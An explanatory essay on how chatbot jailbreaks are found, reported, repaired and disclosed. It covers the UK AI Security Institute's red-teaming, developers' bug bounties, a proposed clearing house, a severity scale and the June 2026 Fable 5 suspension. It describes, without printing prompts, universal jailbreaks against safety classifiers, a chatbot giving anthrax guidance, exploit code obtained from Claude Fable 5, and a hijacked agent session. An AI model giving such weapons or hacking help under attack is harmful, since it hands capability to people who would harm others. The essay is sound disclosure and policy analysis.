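The study is good evidence that an organised group tried to jailbreak chatbots and thought it worth the effort, but weaker evidence of how much the group gained. The former members' accounts depend on their memory and honesty. They described more powerful explosives and better-coordinated attacks, but Juelich did not measure how much of this was due to AI. HSToday notes that Juelich does not claim AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible, and did not test whether the same methods would defeat the latest safeguards.

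It is also not evidence of a biological weapons programme. The group's use of AI remains conventional, and ADF Magazine reports that neither faction has acquired chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that some former members said the group had considered mass-casualty weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's article discusses that willingness alongside what jailbroken models might be able to do, which makes the two sound more closely connected than Juelich's findings show.

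Unlike the people in the uplift trials, Boko Haram's members already had weapons, experience and commanders who could judge whether advice was sensible, so they could use an answer far more easily than a novice starting alone. Juelich told the Washington Examiner that the focus on chemical and biological scenarios overlooks how such groups actually use AI. Some uses don't require a jailbreak. DW reports that a 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at a Finnish school in May 2025 had first used ChatGPT to help write a manifesto.

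## How a broken refusal is reported and repaired, and who can insist on it

When the institute's red team gets past a chatbot's safeguards, it sends its results to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the Times that the companies "actually strengthen their system with us". No British law requires them to, and nobody has reported a fix for the weakness that the four experts exploited in May. The developer may have fixed it within days, or the same software may still get an answer.

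### From the finding to the retest

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of such repairs, which covers the institute's tests of OpenAI's biological safeguards from May to August 2025. The testers described the weaknesses in more than a dozen reports, and OpenAI's staff sorted through them to decide what to change.

OpenAI changed the product's configuration where harmful material could enter or leave without passing through moderation. It responded to some reports by correcting how its software enforced its policy, and to others by giving its classifiers extra training on particular failings. It also kept the universal jailbreaks the institute had found against its monitors and measured the improved monitors against them.

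A gap in the product's configuration is usually easier to repair than a classifier's poor judgement, because the gap stays closed once engineers close it, while extra training only makes a classifier less likely to fail. In July 2025, the institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two conventional security flaws in ChatGPT agent. Combined with an attack on the AI itself, they let an intruder take control of the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, but it gives no repair time for any of the biological jailbreaks.

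Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar experience. Testers from both governments attacked several versions of the company's classifiers and found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of these individually, but it restructured its safeguards in response to one sophisticated universal jailbreak, because a patch would have stopped only that jailbreak and not others of its kind. The testers had also used automated software to produce another universal jailbreak, which Anthropic was still using to improve its safeguards when it published the account. A developer can therefore know about a weakness for some time before it has a good repair.

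The red team then has to check the repair, which is difficult when the failure is rare. Suppose the chatbot in the May test had given a harmful answer to one prompt in 5,000. If the developer changed nothing and the experts sent another 5,000 independent prompts, they would see no harmful answer 37% of the time. Sometimes there is no proper retest, as when the institute received a misconfigured version of GPT-5.5.

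Adam Beaumont, then the institute's director, wrote that its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic had found dozens of weaknesses (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). This is good evidence that the process leads to real repairs. But neither company has said how many reported weaknesses remained unfixed or how long a typical repair took, and both chose which examples to publish.

### Withholding the chatbot's name

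The Times says it "agreed" to withhold the chatbot's name, which implies that somebody asked it to. The reporters don't say whether the institute or the developer asked, or whether the agreement has an end date.

The main argument for withholding the chatbot's name is that it makes the attack harder to copy. If the weakness was still unfixed when the article appeared, people with their own attack software would have known from the name which system to target. But withholding the name gives fairly little protection. The article contains neither the prompts nor the algorithm, so a reader who knew the name would still have to find a working attack. A determined attacker could also already assume that most chatbots were breakable, since the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested by December 2025.

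Secrecy also keeps other researchers from checking the result or finding out whether the weakness is still there. Businesses that build products on the model don't know to ask about a repair. The developer avoids public pressure that might have made it act faster, and its competitors come under suspicion too.

The newspaper was less secretive about the chatbot that gave hacking tips, naming OpenAI as its developer, but the institute had already published its tests of GPT-5.5. An answer about a biological weapon also warrants more caution than hacking tips do. The institute may have had a self-interested reason to prefer silence, since it depends on developers for access and might lose some of it by embarrassing them. There is no evidence that this affected the decision.

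Withholding the name in May was reasonable, but the argument for it gets weaker with time. Once the developer has repaired the weakness, the name is of little use to an attacker, but outsiders still need it to check the repair. If the developer still hasn't repaired the weakness after several months, the public has a stronger claim to know the name.

Computer security has a standard compromise called coordinated disclosure. The person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and keeps quiet for an agreed period, often a few months, so that the vendor can fix it. The finder may then publish. AI developers have only partly adopted this practice.

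### How outsiders report a jailbreak

Independent researchers often can't take a finding straight to a developer's technical staff, as the institute can. In September 2025, the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on computer security, published advice on this problem in *From bugs to bypasses*. They cautiously supported OpenAI's and Anthropic's new bug bounties for jailbreaks.

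According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they recommended that a developer clearly define what counts as a success, deal with known weaknesses before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work and that a bounty doesn't make a model safe by itself. They left difficult questions open, including how to judge a jailbreak's severity, what to do about one that works on several companies' models, and how public a programme should be.

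Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in August 2026 that developers had mostly answered the last question badly. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete ways to report a jailbreak, and that both companies' bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks imposed strict secrecy.

| Developer | Route for a jailbreak report | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks | Accepted applicants only, under a secrecy agreement that covers all findings |
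| Anthropic | Bounty for the same subjects | Accepted applicants only; no disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic | Programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Open to anyone, unpaid, with no secrecy agreement; publication once both sides agree the timing |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form inside the product | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Email address | Outside the company's bounty programme |

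A temporary ban on publishing a working jailbreak for biological weapons is easy to defend, but a permanent ban that also covers general descriptions protects the developer's reputation more than the public. The agreements also don't clearly let a researcher warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Researchers who won't sign them have no safe way to report a weapons-related jailbreak, and some post their findings on social media instead.

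Google has said that disclosure programmes don't suit jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It prefers reports made inside its products. Anthropic's restructuring of its safeguards supports Google's point about the difficulty, but Anthropic began that work because testers had reported a jailbreak. Slow repair is therefore a poor reason to make reporting harder. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's tools, they could mark a reply as unsafe but had no way to explain the method behind it, and they received no acknowledgement.

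Barton-Cooper had a worse experience with xAI. In October 2025, he emailed the company about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced clear guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. He and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from answering, because a record that a company knew of a danger could later help someone prove negligence. They have no direct evidence that this was xAI's reason, and an understaffed inbox would also explain the lack of a personal reply.

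Both authors have a personal interest in the subject. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. He reports that companies dispute the severity of even FAR.AI's findings and set their own timetables for repairs. However, anyone can check the secrecy terms they quote, and an independent survey supports their general complaint.

*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) covers 264 companies from the research firm Gartner's lists of AI products. The researchers searched bounty platforms and the companies' websites for disclosure policies. They found no reporting channel at 96 companies (36%), and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI-specific weaknesses. Vendors usually accepted reports of model extraction (90%), in which an attacker copies a model by questioning it, but seldom accepted reports of jailbreaks (27%).

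The 36% figure overstates how many chatbot developers lack a reporting channel, because many of the companies sell data-analysis tools. Among companies that provide models, only 8% had no channel. The low acceptance of jailbreak reports is more relevant to the May test. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with a public database of AI incidents and found that most incidents involved harmful content, while vendors concentrated on technical flaws. Practice has improved a little since the survey, with Anthropic's open programme for cyber jailbreaks.

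### A clearing house for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to handle these reports. It would accept them all year, check who submitted them and grade them against a common standard with help from specialists. It would then tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and keep the finding secret while the developers worked on repairs. Afterwards, the researcher could publish the finding and collect a reward, and the organisation would publish figures on how often each model failed and how long each repair took.

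Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for ordinary software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to that centre. The tool depends on developers choosing to respond.

A software company can usually publish a patch that removes a flaw, but an AI developer may only be able to make a jailbreak less reliable, so it is hard to say when the secrecy should end. Nobody can repair the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The organisation's collection of working jailbreaks for dangerous subjects would also be an attractive target for thieves. These are reasons to design the organisation carefully, and perhaps to store descriptions of the worst jailbreaks separately from the prompts, but they don't justify the present arrangement, in which one company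 may repair a weakness that its competitors never hear about.

The clearing house could have helped even with the institute's May finding. The institute presumably told the developer, but nobody has said whether it warned other companies whose chatbots might fail the same way. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an agreement under which members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind can share such information, but the public can't see how much they use it.

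A common standard for severity is slightly further along. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on four factors:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools already available
- how many different harmful tasks it works on
- how little effort and skill it takes to turn the method into a working attack
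- how easily an attacker could obtain the method

The total gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. If the first factor scores zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak is level 0. Assessors can raise the final level if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but one that does so today would score zero because every standard scanner already detects it.

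The scale doesn't cover biology, but its questions would help in assessing the anthrax answer. An assessor would first ask whether the answer gave an attacker anything new. Outsiders don't know whether it did. A method scores low for ease of use if it takes many attempts, and zero for availability if a trusted tester keeps it confidential. The May jailbreak could therefore receive a modest score even if the answer was dangerous, so the power to raise the level would matter.

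### What the institute can and can't demand

The institute, OpenAI and Anthropic all describe their work together as voluntary. Beaumont reports that the British government's memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere include commitments to work with the institute. Such memoranda are normally statements of intent rather than enforceable contracts. The institute can't make a company hand over a model, delay a release or repair a weakness, and it can't fine a company that ignores its findings.

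The AI Security Institute can still publish its findings or report them to ministers and the security agencies. Publication is probably its strongest means of pressure, but the institute keeps much of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies. Its blog lists dozens of posts from 2026, on subjects from hacking to chatbots telling users what they want to hear. None of the titles or summaries from May to late October mentions the anthrax test.

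The weakness of voluntary access became obvious in September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the Cabinet Office said the institute was still working closely with Anthropic. Ticong notes that the institute can still find problems after a release, but it misses the period when the developer can change the safeguards before anyone uses the model.

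A likely explanation emerged two weeks later, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. An American official gave two reasons: the developers were American companies, and the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before it let partners have the models.

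The request was for a delay, although some headlines made it sound like a permanent refusal. It came at a busy time. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that on 22 September Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. If American testing finished only shortly before a release, the institute would have little or no time for its own tests.

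The dispute seems to have been short. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), the Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the request. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, so the Telegraph's report was the only source for the reversal.

On 1 December 2026, the institute again published tests of OpenAI's newest model. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reports that both models broke into a simulated company network with their safeguards off. Ordinary customers can't turn the safeguards off, so OpenAI must have given the institute special access. But OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so the results don't show that the institute had the model before the public did. They also concern the models' hacking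 ability, not the strength of their refusals.

The institute therefore still has access to OpenAI's models, but only with the company's consent. The events of September also showed that the American government can interrupt that access with a request.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government responded to an alleged jailbreak far more forcefully than the institute could. On 9 June, Anthropic had released two versions of one model: Claude Fable 5 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for selected partners. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

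The US government used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Its letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller account of a jailbreak that researchers at Amazon used to get the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic says the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new, because when it tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws and every model it tried could write the same code.

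Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). The controls ended on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

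Nearly all the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the jailbreak look minor, and the government may have had information that it didn't share. But the basic sequence is clear. A report of a jailbreak led to a worldwide shutdown within days of launch, and in less than three weeks the developer had a repair that outsiders had tested.

The May finding looks more alarming because the reported answer was a set of instructions for making a biological weapon, while Fable 5 had found flaws that weaker models could also find. Yet the May finding had no known consequence for the developer. The difference in response may have had less to do with the jailbreaks than with the governments. The US government had a strong interest in the new model's hacking ability and a legal power it could use at once, while the institute had only its working relationship with the developer.

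The American action is also a poor model for regulation. The government published no test that Fable 5 had failed and no standard that a repair had to meet. Anthropic objected that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The objection is self-interested but largely correct, given how many systems the institute has broken. Before the launch, the institute, the US government and others had tested Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says they spent thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse.

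The suspension led to some lasting changes. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks and a chance to test the repairs. It also opened the reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure explains why that programme is much more open than the one for biological weapons. If they are right, the secrecy around the May finding removed one of the few things that might have led to a similar improvement in the biological weapons programme.

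### Whether tests should be compulsory

British law does not require developers to submit models to the institute. On 30 November 2026, Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called for an international agreement covering human control of AI, the disclosure of risks and independent checks. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee requested in September.

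The US federal government also relies mainly on voluntary testing. In August 2026, it finalised a framework for testing the most capable models but didn't publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Straits Times reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements but may be changing his position. On 9 October, his AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models.

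The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attack, document the results and reduce serious risks. Developers can do this testing themselves, but the European Commission can also evaluate a model, demand changes and have it withdrawn from the European market. It can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers. An amendment in July 2026 delayed separate duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring.

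Supporters of binding tests argue that a company shouldn't decide for itself whether its product is safe. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute, told the Times that judging this was "the job of democratic institutions". The events of September add a practical argument, because a legal duty would have been much harder to set aside than a voluntary promise. Voluntary tests also tend to reach developers that already take safety seriously, while a careless developer, whose chatbot may most need testing, can decline.

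Anthropic accepts part of this case. It says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", with the same rules for every leading developer. Its support isn't purely a concession, since large companies can sometimes benefit from rules that smaller competitors struggle to meet.

The most serious difficulty with binding tests is deciding what counts as a failure. If one jailbreak were enough, almost every system would fail. If the law let a system pass despite some jailbreaks, officials would need to say how much expert effort a safeguard must withstand, and the answer would depend on the subject, the testers and the model's abilities. A fixed standard could also go out of date within months.

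Compulsion might also damage the cooperation that makes the present tests effective. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute unfinished safeguards, internal documents and unprotected versions of their models. A company that faced a ban if testers succeeded would have good reason to hand over only what the law required. The institute would need more staff to test every important release on a deadline. A British law would also have little power over a developer that didn't offer its products in Britain, and tests before release wouldn't protect against jailbreaks discovered later.

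These objections apply much more strongly to a pass mark than to a duty to cooperate. A law could require developers to give testers adequate access, answer their reports by a deadline and allow a retest, without requiring a chatbot to resist every attack. It could let testers keep dangerous details secret while telling ministers or a regulator which weaknesses remained unrepaired. Under such a law, the developer of the chatbot in the May test would have had to tell the British government whether it had repaired the weakness, even if the newspaper never printed its name.
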